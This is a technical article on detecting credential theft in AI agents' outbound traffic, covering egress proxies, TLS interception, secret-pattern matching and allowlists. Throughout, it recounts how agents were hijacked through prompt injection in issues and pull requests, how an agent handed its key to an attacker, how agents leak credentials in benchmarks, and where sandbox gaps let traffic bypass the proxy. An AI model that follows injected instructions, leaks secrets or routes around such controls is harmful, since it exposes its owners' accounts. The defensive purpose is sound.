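# Detecting stolen credentials in an AI agent's outbound web traffic: request inspection, volume monitoring and rate limits

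## How a compromised agent can send credentials out

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a command shell or a web client, that acts over many steps. Most agents need credentials, which are secret values that grant access to a service, such as API keys, tokens, passwords and private keys. They also need a network connection, because the services they use run elsewhere. An attacker who gains control of an agent can try to make it send its credentials to a place the attacker can read. Security engineers call this unauthorised sending of data exfiltration, and they call all traffic that leaves the agent's environment egress. To counter exfiltration, defenders can inspect the agent's outbound web requests for credentials, monitor how much data it sends, and limit how fast it can send data.

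Even one lost key can be expensive. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, described losing one in March 2026, when a researcher was running agents on a personal cloud server behind a Google login. A flaw in the app silently disabled the login, and for several days anyone on the internet could reach the server. An attacker asked an agent to reveal its model-provider key, and over three weeks used about $600,000 worth of credits, which the model developer had given METR for free. Staff were used to very heavy usage and spurious rate-limit errors, the internal dashboard did not show rate-limited requests to everyone, and the key had no spending limit.

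The agent handed over the key in its reply to the attacker rather than in a web request, so a control that reads outbound requests would probably have missed it. Network controls cover only one of several ways out, and NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* also describes secrets leaving through chat. The company's red team, which attacks systems to test them, coaxed several secrets out of agents through the chat window even though network rules blocked direct exfiltration.

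### Why secrets, untrusted text and a connection meet in one agent

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. A coding agent normally has all three. It reads issues, documentation and other people's source code, installs packages, calls services, and logs in to them as the developer. Ganesan (2026), in *Agent Authenticator*, notes that agents usually inherit whatever credentials are already in the developer's environment. Most of these are bearer secrets, which anyone with a copy can use from any machine for everything they permit.

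Better arrangements exist but are not yet the norm. Ganesan cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source servers for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Of these servers, 88% require credentials and 53% rely on static API keys or personal access tokens. Only 8.5% use OAuth, whose tokens can be limited in scope and set to expire.

Secrets also spread to places an agent can reach by running commands. NVIDIA's testers found tokens in code repositories, configuration files, shell history and environment variables. Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners’ secrets on GitHub* reports that when a developer tells the coding agent Claude Code to stop asking about a command, the tool saves the exact command, including any password in it, to a settings file. The security company Apiiro found 2,539 secrets in public copies of such files. Users also paste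 keys into the chat, as *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) points out. These keys then sit in the model's context window, the text it works from at each step. *Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026) observes that production agents routinely mix keys and passwords there with web pages, emails and tool output.

Some designs try to keep either credentials or network access away from the agent. For example, the agent can hold a stand-in credential that a proxy replaces with the real one in outgoing requests. But Waldrep (2026), in *4 Ways Your AI Coding Agent Exfiltrates Secrets*, argues that an agent with no credentials or no network access is useless for most of the jobs people want done. This seems right for coding agents.

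### Routes to compromise

A compromised agent is one whose actions an attacker steers. One way to compromise an agent, specific to language models, is prompt injection, in which the attacker places text in material the agent reads and the agent follows it as an instruction. Fortune (2025) reported critical vulnerabilities that exposed coding tools from Cursor, GitHub and Google to prompt injection. According to eSecurity Planet's *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents*, researchers at the 2026 Black Hat security conference showed that a prompt injection in a GitHub issue could take over Claude Code in Anthropic's own repository and steal GitHub and Anthropic credentials. The vendors shipped similar configurations as defaults, so their customers could have had the same weakness.

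In *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), the company behind the coding agent Cline describes how an outsider came to use one of its publishing tokens. In December 2025, the company set up an agent to sort incoming GitHub issues and gave it a shell. Any GitHub user could open an issue and try to instruct the agent through it. The agent had few permissions, but it shared a storage cache with the workflow that published new releases, and that workflow held the publishing tokens. A security researcher, Adnan Khan, reported the problem on 1 January 2026 and made it public on 9 February. Cline then tried to replace its tokens but deleted the wrong one. On 17 February, an outsider used the surviving token to publish an unauthorised version of the product, which carried a harmless payload and stayed up for about eight hours. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) attributes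 this to an unknown actor who exploited the same flaw. The sorting agent never held the token, which suggests that an inventory of an agent's own secrets can understate what an attacker could reach through it.

Malicious code is an older route. Strumpflohner recounts in *S1ngularity* that in August 2025 attackers stole the publishing token of Nx, a popular build tool, and published malicious versions for four hours. The packages searched developers' machines for sensitive data and uploaded it to public GitHub repositories. GitGuardian (2025), a company that scans for leaked secrets, counted 2,349 distinct secrets in those repositories, about half of them still valid when it wrote. The malware did most of this with ordinary code, but it also tried to use AI command-line tools on the same machines to look for secrets. Of the 366 systems where it tried this, 95 produced the file it requested.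 GitGuardian infers that many of the models refused, and some did so explicitly, though a file could also be missing for more ordinary reasons.

Agents also load skills, which are packages of written instructions and code that teach an agent a task. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) examined 17,022 skills and found credential leakage in 520, about 3%. Some of the leaks were due to carelessness. For example, one web-scraping skill had session cookies written into it as a default value and sent them with every request. In 76.3% of the cases, the leak depended on both the instructions and the code, so a scan of the code alone would tend to miss it.

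An attacker can also steal access to the agent. *New Aoki Infostealer Targets AI Coding Assistant Credentials* (Coker, 2026) reports a Symantec warning about malware that steals keys and tokens from several coding assistants. *Stolen Claude API keys can turn Claude Code into a remote-controlled implant* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes a laboratory test in which researchers at the security company Darktrace used stolen credentials to steer a coding agent and extract a 1 GB file. All the traffic went to the model provider's normal address. Darktrace has not seen the technique in real attacks.

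An agent can leak credentials without an attacker. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding assistant that could not find a configuration file, read far more of the machine's settings than it needed, and leaked production passwords. Credentials can also be stolen without going through the agent. *OpenCode breach exposes AI credentials, triggers unauthorized charges* (Global Security Mag, 2026) reports that the attackers who took AI-provider keys from the company OpenCode in October 2026 targeted the console that manages its users' credentials. Inspecting an agent's traffic would not obviously have helped in that case.

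### The parts of an HTTP request

Most of what an agent sends travels as HTTP requests, the messages that web clients send to servers. Here is a harmless one, with invented names, in which a coding agent opens an issue about a broken link:

```
POST /repos/acme/shop/issues?notify=none HTTP/1.1
Host: api.codehost.example
Authorization: Bearer [40-byte API token]
User-Agent: coding-agent/2.1
Content-Type: application/json
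Content-Length: 58

{"title": "Fix broken link in README", "labels": ["docs"]}
```

| Part | In this request | Can a credential sit there? |
|---|---|---|
| Method (what the client wants done) | `POST` | In practice no: it is one of a few fixed words |
| Host (which server) | `api.codehost.example` | Yes, inside a longer name, which the machine looks up before it sends the request |
| Path (which resource on the server) | `/repos/acme/shop/issues` | Yes |
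| Query string (options after the question mark) | `notify=none` | Yes |
| Headers (labelled lines about the request) | `Authorization` and the lines after it | Yes, and one legitimately does here |
| Body (the content) | the text in braces | Yes, and it has the most room |

The `Authorization` header makes theft harder to detect. Every authenticated request contains a real credential, so finding one doesn't show that it is being stolen. Waldrep points out that sending a key in a header is correct usage if the request goes to the service that issued the key, but theft if it goes to an attacker's server. A control therefore has to check whether each credential belongs with that destination and in that part of the request.

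A leaked token is also hard to detect from the size of the request. The whole request is 285 bytes, including the token. A second copy of the token in the body would add 40 bytes, about as much as a slightly longer issue title would.

### A standing example, and three controls

Suppose a coding agent holds three credentials: a 40-byte API token for a code host, a 1.7 KB private key (about the size of a 2,048-bit RSA key in its usual text form), and a key for its model provider. It needs to contact only the code host, a package registry and the model provider, so its owner could give it an allowlist, which permits requests to those destinations and refuses all others.

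The allowlist helps, but an agent can still send credentials out through the sites on it. The stolen Nx data went to GitHub, a code host that many developers' agents have to reach. Ganesan lists a 2026 case called Comment and Control, in which a crafted pull-request title hijacked several coding agents, which then leaked secrets back through the code host. In Darktrace's test, the data left through the model provider. Request inspection, volume monitoring and rate limits matter most for traffic that the allowlist lets through.

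- **Request inspection** searches each outbound request for credentials, usually at an egress proxy, a server that all of the agent's outbound requests must pass through.
- **Volume monitoring** records how much each agent sends, and raises an alert when the amount departs from that agent's normal traffic.
- **A rate limit** caps how many requests or bytes an agent can send in a given time.

Request inspection can detect or block a leak, volume monitoring mainly detects leaks, and a rate limit mainly slows them. Detection may come after the credential has gone, and the defender then has to revoke it before anyone uses it. GitGuardian puts the time from theft to use at two to four hours. Blocking stops the request before it reaches its destination. Slowing a leak makes the data take longer to leave, which gives the defender more time to react but still lets the data out.

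How well these controls work depends on the size of what is stolen. Darktrace's 1 GB file is 25 million times as large as the 40-byte token, and a control that would easily catch the file may miss the token if it leaves in a single request. Each control should therefore be assessed on whether it can detect or stop the loss of something as small as one key.

A detector's false positive rate is the share of harmless requests that it flags, and its precision is the share of flagged requests that are real leaks. Because agents send a great many harmless requests and leaks are rare, a detector that flags only a tiny share of harmless requests can still have low precision, with false alarms far outnumbering real leaks. Someone then has to review each false alarm or let the proxy block legitimate work.

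## Where outbound requests can be read

Request inspection works only where requests are readable, and at an egress proxy they often aren't. Most web traffic uses HTTPS, which encrypts each request with a protocol called TLS before it leaves the program that made it. A proxy that only forwards this traffic can't read the parts of the request where a stolen credential would normally be.

### One HTTPS request through a proxy

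In the previous section's example, a coding agent opens an issue at `api.codehost.example`. The agent's web client first sends the proxy an unencrypted request for a connection to that host. If the host is on the allowlist, the proxy opens the connection and then copies encrypted bytes in both directions. Only the client and the code host have the keys, so the proxy can record the host name, the time and roughly how much data went each way, but not the path, headers or body. If the agent put a second copy of its token in the body, the proxy would record about 40 more bytes and nothing else unusual.

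With TLS interception, the proxy decrypts the request on the way. This relies on certificates, which are signed statements that an encryption key belongs to a particular host, and on certificate authorities, which sign them.

1. The proxy creates its own certificate for `api.codehost.example` and signs it with a certificate authority that the owner has installed on the agent's machine.
2. The client trusts that authority, so it accepts the certificate and encrypts the request with keys the proxy has.
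3. The proxy decrypts the request and can read all of it.
4. If the rules permit the request, the proxy opens a second TLS connection to the real code host and sends the request on.

Once the proxy has decrypted a request, it can apply finer rules than a list of hosts. OpenShell, NVIDIA's sandbox for agents, decrypts traffic and can apply such rules. In a worked example, NVIDIA lets one web client send GitHub's API only GET, HEAD and OPTIONS requests, which read data. A similar rule for our code host would stop the example request, which is a POST. It would not stop every theft, because a GET request can still carry a credential in its path, query string or headers.

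Decryption also makes the host check more reliable. The client supplies the host name in the first, unencrypted message, and Anthropic warns that a program can sometimes use a technique called domain fronting to get past a filter that relies on that name. According to NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance*, OpenShell compares the host named inside the decrypted request with the destination and requires them to match.

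Requests don't need to be intercepted if the agent sends them directly to the proxy. Cloudflare's *Data Loss Prevention (DLP)* describes a gateway of this kind, which scans prompts and responses without a special certificate but handles only traffic to model providers. *Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) describes a similar design for nine agents in production at a healthcare technology company. Each agent sends its requests to a helper container that runs alongside it, which adds the real credential and forwards them.

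### What interception breaks, and what it adds

The agent's programs have to trust the proxy's certificate authority, but they don't all use the same list of trusted authorities. OpenShell generates a new authority for each sandbox and sets six environment variables so that common tools, including curl, Git and Node, accept it. A program that uses none of them would probably reject the proxy's certificate, and its requests would fail. The authority's private key needs protection because anyone who has it can impersonate any website to the machines that trust the authority. Because each sandbox has its own authority, a stolen key endangers only that sandbox.

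Some programs accept only a particular certificate or key for a given server, a practice called pinning. These programs reject the proxy's certificate even if the machine trusts it. Interception also fails when a server requires the client to prove its identity with a certificate, because the proxy doesn't have the client's private key. OpenShell lets the owner turn off decryption for these destinations. The proxy then relays the traffic without reading it, so requests to those destinations can't be inspected. If OpenShell also manages a credential for such a destination, NVIDIA requires the owner to approve the exception explicitly.

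Scanning responses can interfere with streaming, in which a model provider sends an answer piece by piece as the model writes it. Cloudflare's gateway scans the whole response before releasing any of it, so the client receives nothing until the model has finished. Scanning only requests avoids this delay and seems sensible when the main concern is an agent sending credentials out, because those credentials are in the request.

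Large request bodies are also hard to inspect, because a proxy normally holds a body in memory while it searches it, so operators tend to cap the size. When a body exceeds the cap, the proxy can either refuse it, which breaks legitimate uploads, or forward some of it unread. Refusing is safer for an agent that holds credentials, because the owner will notice a failed upload and can make an exception, whereas nobody may notice that an upload went through unread. Even below the cap, a scanner may skip some content. Cloudflare's, for example, reads the text of a body but not its images, file attachments or other binary data.

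Interception adds some delay because the proxy has to set up a second encrypted connection and scan the request. This delay is probably small compared with the model's response time. Maiti found that a different safeguard, which isolates the agent from the machine's operating system, added 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new connection, while the model took 500 to 3,000 milliseconds to respond. A busy proxy could still become a bottleneck. Microsoft warns that its host-name filter may slow down above roughly 1,000 requests per second from one pod, a small group of containers (cited in Podala Narasimha, 2026, *Containing the Autonomous Operator*).

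A more serious drawback is that a decrypting proxy handles every credential its agents legitimately send. If it logs full requests, the log will contain working credentials. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (Niu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in a different component, the gateway, which is the program that runs the tools of always-on personal agents such as OpenClaw. The gateway logs every tool call with its full arguments, unencrypted, in a file the agent can read. A later, apparently harmless request to check the log can then expose any credential in those arguments again.

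Egress proxies need the protections that Niu and colleagues found missing there: removing secrets before writing the log, restricting who can read it, and protecting it from changes. For most investigations, the proxy could log the host, method, size and decision. It could also store a keyed hash of any credential it finds, a fingerprint that lets an investigator identify which credential was sent without the log containing it.

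### What current agent sandboxes read

Several widely used sandboxes check where a request is going but not what it contains. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* says that Claude Code's built-in proxy checks the requested host name and does not decrypt TLS. A third-party guide, Jiangren's *Claude Code Sandboxing*, describes this as the default, so other settings may now behave differently. Owners who want inspection can connect their own proxy. Docker has also described its sandbox proxy as filtering by domain without inspecting content. GitHub lets the owner of a Copilot agent allow a whole domain or only part of a site. Vaughan's *Codex CLI Network Proxy* (2026) describes a "limited" mode in OpenAI's Codex that permits only request methods that read data. This mode also disables SOCKS5, a general-purpose tunnelling protocol, because the proxy can't determine what an encrypted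 tunnel is being used for.

| Sandbox | What it checks | Other limits |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA OpenShell | Decrypts HTTPS by default; can check method and path | Relays non-HTTP traffic to allowed destinations unread |
| Claude Code shell sandbox | Host name, by default | Covers shell commands only |
| Docker sandboxes | Domain | Blocks raw TCP and UDP connections |
| GitHub Copilot firewall | Domain, or a URL and the paths below it | Covers only processes the agent starts through its shell tool |
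| Codex, limited mode | Domain and method | Disables SOCKS5 |

A proxy that decrypts traffic may still block nothing. If the owner of an OpenShell sandbox allows a host but writes no request rules for it, the proxy permits any method and path there. If the owner adds rules, the default is an audit mode, which logs violations but still forwards the requests. NVIDIA recommends starting in this mode to check that the rules fit the agent's work, then switching to enforcement. Rules about methods and paths don't detect credentials, so the owner needs other rules for that, such as patterns that match known key formats.

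### Closing the other ways out

A proxy is only useful if the agent cannot bypass it. Ordinary programs use a proxy because they are configured to, and a compromised agent can ignore that configuration. The network therefore has to block all outbound traffic that doesn't go through the proxy. A design published by the CNCF, a foundation that supports open-source infrastructure software, uses the web server NGINX as the proxy and firewall rules to drop all other outbound traffic.

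OpenShell goes further and, in some configurations, gives the agent no network. Its Docker version switches off the container's networking and leaves only a private channel to the proxy, and its virtual machines have no network device. On Kubernetes, which runs containers across many machines, the restriction depends on the cluster's network software, and NVIDIA advises operators to check that this software enforces it.

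Coding tools often leave more ways around the proxy. Claude Code's sandbox is off by default, and if it can't start, the tool runs commands without it unless the owner has chosen otherwise. When a command fails inside the sandbox, the agent may also retry it outside, and Anthropic notes that in the most permissive mode this retry needs no approval. An owner who relies on the proxy should turn these fallbacks off.

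Tool servers can be a larger gap. If an agent posts messages through an MCP server, the server makes the web request over its own connection, and a proxy that covers only the agent's shell never receives it. Two of the products in the table have this gap. GitHub's firewall doesn't apply to MCP servers or to configured setup steps. In Claude Code, local MCP servers and the built-in web tools run outside the sandbox, and the list of allowed domains for shell commands doesn't restrict the tool that fetches web pages. Anthropic's remedy is to run the whole Claude Code process inside a container, a virtual machine or its standalone sandbox.

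Podala Narasimha recommends denying outbound traffic by default for tool servers as well as agents. In one of his scenarios, a third-party server changes its tool's description so that agents include a secret when they call the tool. If the operator runs that server behind the same restrictions, the server can't forward the secret to an arbitrary host. His analysis of this case is theoretical, and he reports no tests. When another company runs the tool server, the operator can inspect what the agent sends to the server but not what the server does next.

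An HTTP proxy doesn't inspect traffic that uses other protocols. The most important example is DNS, which translates host names into addresses, because a machine normally sends its lookups to a separate server. OpenShell's proxy does the lookup itself, and only after the policy has allowed the connection. McCanna's *Inspecting Claude Code’s Network Traffic with Linux Namespaces and MITM Proxying* suggests a DNS server that answers only for permitted domains. Restricting connections is not enough by itself. For example, one of Podala Narasimha's sample policies limits an agent's external connections to a single model provider but lets it look up any name. The simplest way to handle other protocols is to block them, as Docker does, unless the agent's work requires them.

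### Telling agents apart

When several agents share a host, their requests often reach the proxy from the same network address. An alert then identifies only the machine, so the owner doesn't know which agent to stop or whose keys to revoke. One solution is to give each agent its own network namespace, a Linux feature that gives a group of processes its own network interfaces and addresses. McCanna uses one to observe Claude Code. Podala Narasimha gives each agent a separate account on the cluster, and Maiti gives each agent its own helper container, which has much the same effect.

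OpenShell also links each connection to the program that made it. A rule can let Git reach the code host while blocking other programs. The sandbox records a fingerprint of the program file the first time the program runs and blocks the connection if the file later changes. This should stop malware that arrives as a new program and makes its own connections. It offers less protection against a compromised agent, which can run Git.

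Identifying the agent that sent a request doesn't show what prompted it. Niu and colleagues point out that these agents use one set of credentials for everything, so a message looks the same to an email service whether the user, an installed skill or a malicious document prompted it. To find the cause, an investigator has to match the proxy's record with the agent's earlier steps. The CNCF design produces a trace record for every request so that investigators can do this.

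### Inspecting the host and the tool call

Defenders can also trace activity on the agent's own machine to record which files a process opens, which programs it starts and where it connects. On Linux, tools such as Tetragon and Falco do this with eBPF, a way of running small monitoring programs inside the operating system's kernel. In Podala Narasimha's example policy for sandboxes that don't need access tokens, Tetragon kills any process that tries to open a token file.

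Tracing can catch a theft before any request exists. In our standing example, it could show that an unfamiliar program had opened the 1.7 KB private key. But coding agents read configuration files constantly, and many of those reads look the same whether or not an attacker prompted them. If the credential is already in the agent's context window, there may be no suspicious file access to record. Kernel tracing also usually misses the content of HTTPS requests, because programs encrypt them first. Some tools can read the data before encryption by attaching to the encryption library, but they need to support each library the agent's programs use.

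A third place to read outbound requests is the tool call, the structured message in which a model names a tool and supplies its arguments. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes a firewall for tool calls that modifies the software connecting a model to its tools. The firewall pauses each call and extracts all the text from the arguments, including text nested inside other structures. It then compares the text with 22 patterns and a set of policies, and either allows the call, blocks it or holds it for human review. If there is too much text to extract in full, it marks the call as suspicious.

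Yuan and colleagues tested Aegis on 48 attacks, and it blocked all of them. Six of 500 harmless calls (1.2%) were false positives, all of them database queries that resembled an attack. The median delay was 8.3 milliseconds over 1,000 calls on a local installation, although a chart in the same paper shows 8.1.

These results are weak evidence about credential theft. The 48 attacks were built for the study from known techniques, and only two were exfiltration. Most of the others targeted databases, shells and prompts. Even at a 1.2% false positive rate, an agent that makes 1,000 calls a day would be interrupted about 12 times, if its work resembled the test set.

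Niu and colleagues provide broader evidence that tool calls are worth inspecting. They planted marked credentials in the workspaces of three agent platforms, ran 406 attack tasks with each of five models from late 2025 and early 2026, and searched nine output channels for the markers. External services were simulated, so no real data leaked. In the 146 tasks about data crossing a trust boundary, attack success rates ranged from 4.8% to 67.8%, depending on the platform and model.

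An agent could keep a credential out of its reply to the user and still expose it in the gateway log. Credentials could also leak through tool arguments. On the standard OpenClaw platform, the model wrote notifications as free text and could leave the credential out. SeClaw, a hardened variant, instead used a structured tool call with a required message field, and some models put the credential there. A monitor that read only the chat would have missed this leak, but one that read tool arguments could have found it.

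The same benchmark also shows a weakness of tool-call inspection. Malicious plugins, which run as ordinary code inside the gateway, succeeded in every test on the two platforms that load them. The model played no part in these attacks, so there was no tool call to check. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in Aegis, which can't stop calls made outside the software it modifies. The malicious Nx packages would probably also have been hard to catch by inspecting tool calls, because a call to install a package doesn't show what the package will do.

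| Inspection point | What it can read | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Egress proxy with TLS interception | The full HTTP request, from any program that has to use the proxy | Traffic exempt from decryption, other protocols, and the reason for the request |
| Host-level tracing | Files opened, programs started, connections made | Usually the content of encrypted requests, and theft of a credential already in context |
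| Tool-call check | The tool's name and arguments, before anything runs | What a script or package does once it is running, and code that makes no tool call |

The proxy is the best place to start detecting credential theft because it can inspect a request whether the model or malicious code produced it. The other two places are most useful for showing what happened before the request.

### The allowlist and its gap

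The proxy can apply the allowlist before it reads any content, so it can refuse a request without having to recognise the credential inside. In Maiti's deployment, each type of agent has its own list. Research and development agents can reach only their model provider, GitHub and the project-management service Linear. Operations agents can reach the model provider, Slack and Telegram.

Keeping such a list accurate takes some work. Maiti enforced it partly with network rules based on IP addresses, which large services change often. Rules based on host names avoid this problem, but Podala Narasimha found that only two of the three main cloud providers' Kubernetes services support them natively. Agents also need new destinations from time to time. In OpenShell, a person approves each one, and the approval lasts as long as the sandbox exists, so a hasty decision can leave a destination open long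 after the task that needed it.

The main gap is that a permitted service may store or publish text. Docker and Anthropic both warn that allowing a broad domain such as github.com can let data out. GitHub's recommended list for Copilot, which is on by default, includes the package registries of 12 programming languages, and registries distribute what people upload. Every destination on Maiti's lists for research and operations agents, except the model provider, is a service where users post or store text. Darktrace's test showed that the model provider is not necessarily safe either, and an agent that uses a hosted model must be able to reach its provider.

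A decrypting proxy can narrow the gap by limiting what the agent may do on each service. In the standing example, the owner could allow POST requests only to paths under `/repos/acme/`, which would stop the agent from writing to an attacker's repository. But if `acme/shop` is public, the agent could still post the token in an issue there, where anyone could read it. That request would have a permitted host, path and method, and the right `Authorization` header. To stop it, the proxy would have to recognise the second copy of the token in the body.

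## Recognising a credential in a single request

To catch the token that the compromised agent posted in a public issue, the proxy has to examine the text of the decrypted request. It can search that text for known credential formats, verify checksums, measure how random each string looks, compare the text with a list of the agent's own credentials, or run a trained classifier. It then has to decide whether any credential it finds belongs in that request.

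### Fixed formats

Many providers issue credentials in a recognisable format. GitHub's personal access tokens, for example, consist of `ghp_` followed by 36 letters and digits. A scanner stores each format as a regular expression, a pattern that describes a set of strings, and flags any text that matches. A match usually identifies the provider, so the defender knows where to revoke the credential.

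GitHub introduced its prefixes in 2021 and, in *Authentication token format updates are generally available* (2021), encouraged users to reset older tokens so that its scanner could detect them. The older tokens were 40 hexadecimal characters (the digits 0 to 9 and the letters a to f). GitHub explains that these were indistinguishable from SHA hashes, which Git uses to identify each saved version of a project. GitHub expected the prefix alone to cut the false positive rate of its secret scanning to 0.5%. It put an underscore in the prefix because Base64, a common way of writing binary data as text, doesn't use that character, so encoded data can't contain the prefix by accident. The underscore helps less in web requests, because URL-safe Base64 does use underscores.

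If a credential format has no prefix, a scanner can require a telltale word nearby. *A Comparative Study of Software Secrets Reporting by Secret Detection Tools* (Basak, Cox and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a rule for Strava API keys, which accepts any 40 lower-case letters and digits, but only if the word "strava" appears within 40 characters of them. Such rules can still produce false positives. TruffleHog, a widely used open-source scanner, flagged part of a link to GitLab's documentation because it had the right length and the word "gitlab" was close by. Other false positives included a dummy payment key made of repeated 1s and a template that contained the opening line of a private key but no key.

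Format rules miss any credential they don't describe. Passwords have no fixed format, and a public scanner has no rules for a company's internal tokens. Rules can also miss credentials they are meant to cover. In *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection*, Mishra (2026) generated artificial keys from 24 rules of the author's own scanner and placed them in contexts such as a JSON value or a URL's query string. In ten ordinary contexts, the correct rule recognised more than 99.7% of the keys. It recognised only 52% of keys that ended in a hyphen, because some rules required a letter, digit or underscore at the end. An entropy check caught about half of the missed keys but reported them as less severe. If keys for the email service SendGrid end in a random character, as Mishra assumes, the scanner would miss about one in 64 of them.

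Gitleaks, another popular scanner, had a separate fault that made it miss six of the nine credential types it covered when certain characters followed the key. TruffleHog had neither problem but covered the fewest types. Mishra also tried two repairs to the faulty rules. The first looked correct but broke two rules in a case they had previously handled, and Mishra found this only by rerunning the whole test. Owners who write rules for a proxy could test them the same way, by placing generated keys in the kinds of requests their agents send.

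### Built-in checksums

Some tokens contain a checksum, a short value computed from the rest of the token. In a GitHub token, the last six characters encode a 32-bit checksum. The secret scanner keyhog computes the checksum from the 30 random characters after the prefix and compares it with those six, without needing to contact GitHub. A random string has about a 1 in 57 billion chance of passing this check, because six digits and upper- or lower-case letters can be arranged in 62⁶ ways and only one is correct. GitHub's *Announcing npm's new access token format* describes the same design for npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages.

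When a token format includes a prefix and a checksum, a scanner almost never mistakes random data for a token. But a valid checksum doesn't show that the token works. A revoked token still passes, and so does a made-up token in test data if its author computed the checksum correctly. TruffleHog can check with the provider whether a credential is live, although at a proxy this would delay the request. Passwords and many providers' keys have no checksum, which is a larger limitation.

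### Entropy

Random keys tend to use many different characters about equally often, and entropy measures this. The formula is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of the string made up of character i. In `key1key2`, the letters k, e and y each make up a quarter of the string and the digits 1 and 2 each make up an eighth. Each letter contributes ¼ × 2 = 0.5 and each digit contributes ⅛ × 3 = 0.375. The total is 3 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.375 = 2.25 bits per character.

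A string's entropy is highest when all its characters are different, so the entropy of a string of n characters can't exceed log₂(n). For `key1key2`, which has eight characters, the maximum is 3. Hexadecimal text uses only 16 different characters, so its entropy can't exceed log₂(16) = 4, however long it is.

Because of these limits, no single threshold suits every format. A threshold of 4.5 would miss every hexadecimal key and every string of 22 characters or fewer. *SecretSifter* (Gorijala, 2026) describes a scanner for web traffic with a default threshold of 3.5. That catches most long hexadecimal keys, but plenty of harmless text also exceeds it.

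| String | Characters | Entropy | Is it secret? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `key1key2` | 8 | 2.25 | Possibly, as a weak password |
| SHA-1 hash of an empty file | 40 | 3.74 | No, it is a public constant |
| `0123456789abcdef` | 16 | 4.00 | No |
| `ThisIsAReallyLongString` | 23 | 4.09 | No |
| A random-looking key | 47 | 4.12 | Yes |

The last two strings come from Basak and colleagues, whose slightly different scores put the phrase above the key. The phrase and the key score almost the same by either calculation. The formula also ignores the order of the characters, so the sixteen hexadecimal characters listed in sequence get the highest score possible for a hexadecimal string.

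A coding agent's normal requests are full of high-entropy values, including commit hashes, package checksums, random session and request identifiers, and images encoded as text. Signed links also have high entropy because they contain a long signature. A signed link is a limited credential, since anyone who has it can usually open one file for a short time, but programs send such links constantly in ordinary work.

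Entropy is therefore more useful for checking a candidate than for finding one. *WildCode Revisited* (2025) searched people's chatbot conversations for credentials and found 1,380 that matched its patterns. It then used a small classifier, which relied most on digits and entropy, to separate real secrets from placeholders. That result may partly reflect the training data, which was generated from rules and included 50,000 deliberately high-entropy strings.

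### Comparison with the agent's own credentials

The owner knows at least some of the credentials an agent holds, so the proxy can search each request for those exact values. In the standing example, it would search for the code-host token, the private key and the model-provider key. A match is very strong evidence that the request contains the credential, because unrelated text has a negligible chance of containing a particular 40-character random token. Exact comparison also works for credentials with no recognisable format, such as a long database password.

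The list of credentials needs protection. The proxy can store keyed hashes instead of the credentials, then hash every stretch of a request that is as long as a credential and compare the results, though this takes more computing. If the proxy adds the real credentials to outgoing requests, as in Maiti's design, it has them anyway.

The main weakness is that the list may be incomplete. NVIDIA's testers found tokens in places such as shell history, where an owner may not know they exist. Services can also issue new tokens while the agent is working, so the list has to update automatically. Short passwords cause false matches. If a database password is `admin`, the proxy will find it in a lot of harmless text, and the best remedy is to change the password.

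Even an unaltered credential can look different from one request to another. A private key usually covers many lines, and JSON writes each line break as a two-character code. Basak and colleagues had to use approximate matching to compare scanners' reports, because different tools printed the same private key with different line breaks and header lines. A proxy can avoid most such mismatches by decoding the body and removing line breaks before comparing. The next section covers deliberate changes to a credential, which are harder to handle.

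### Learned classifiers

A classifier learns to recognise credentials from labelled examples and can take the surrounding words into account. If a message says that the database password is "bluebird", a classifier might recognise the password even though no format rule or entropy threshold would.

*IssueGuard* (2026) tested this approach on issue reports, the kind of text our compromised agent posted. It used CodeBERT, a small language model for code, with extra training for this task. The classifier found 93% of the real secrets (recall), and 92% of the strings it flagged were real secrets (precision). TruffleHog and Gitleaks had similar recall, at 94% and 90%, but only about half of what they flagged was real. The classifier therefore did better mainly because it rejected more harmless strings, such as placeholders.

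de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2026), in *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter*, describe a classifier for personal data and secrets that is small enough to run on a laptop. They tested it on CredData, a collection of source code with labelled credentials. It found 96.5% of the credential text, and 75% of the text it flagged was correct. These figures count small pieces of text, and the results were lower when the researchers required the exact start and end of each credential.

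In short synthetic English examples, the classifier found 71% of secrets when the sentence said what the value was before giving it, 42% when the explanation came afterwards, and 36% when there was no explanation. A stolen key is unlikely to come with a label, so the last figure may be the most relevant here. de Bourcy and colleagues also warn that the classifier can miss new credential formats and wrongly flag hashes and sample keys. The owner can trade recall against precision by adjusting how much it flags.

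### Whether the credential belongs at the destination

A perfect credential detector would still flag nearly every authenticated request. To separate normal use from theft, the proxy needs a rule that ties each credential to its permitted destinations and to the part of the request where it belongs. For the standing example, the rule could look like this:

| Credential | Permitted host | Permitted part |
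|---|---|---|
| Code-host token | `api.codehost.example` | `Authorization` header |
| Private key | None | None |
| Model-provider key | The model provider | The provider's authentication header |

The private key has no permitted destination because programs use it on the agent's own machine, for example to sign a message, and send only the result. If the key itself appears in a request, something has gone wrong.

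Even an uncompromised agent is a poor place to enforce this rule. *CredLeakBench* (2026) found that agents rarely check where they are sending a credential unless prompted, and tend to treat a link in an email as authorised. When the researchers gave GPT-5-mini the official domain and told it to compare the destination with it, its leakage in one setting fell from 71.9% to 22.4%. Agents that did check often looked only at the host name. Claude Opus 4.8 leaked credentials in 9.4% of cases with a look-alike domain, but in 90.6% of cases where the host name was right and the connection was unencrypted. The proxy's rule should therefore require HTTPS as well as the correct host.

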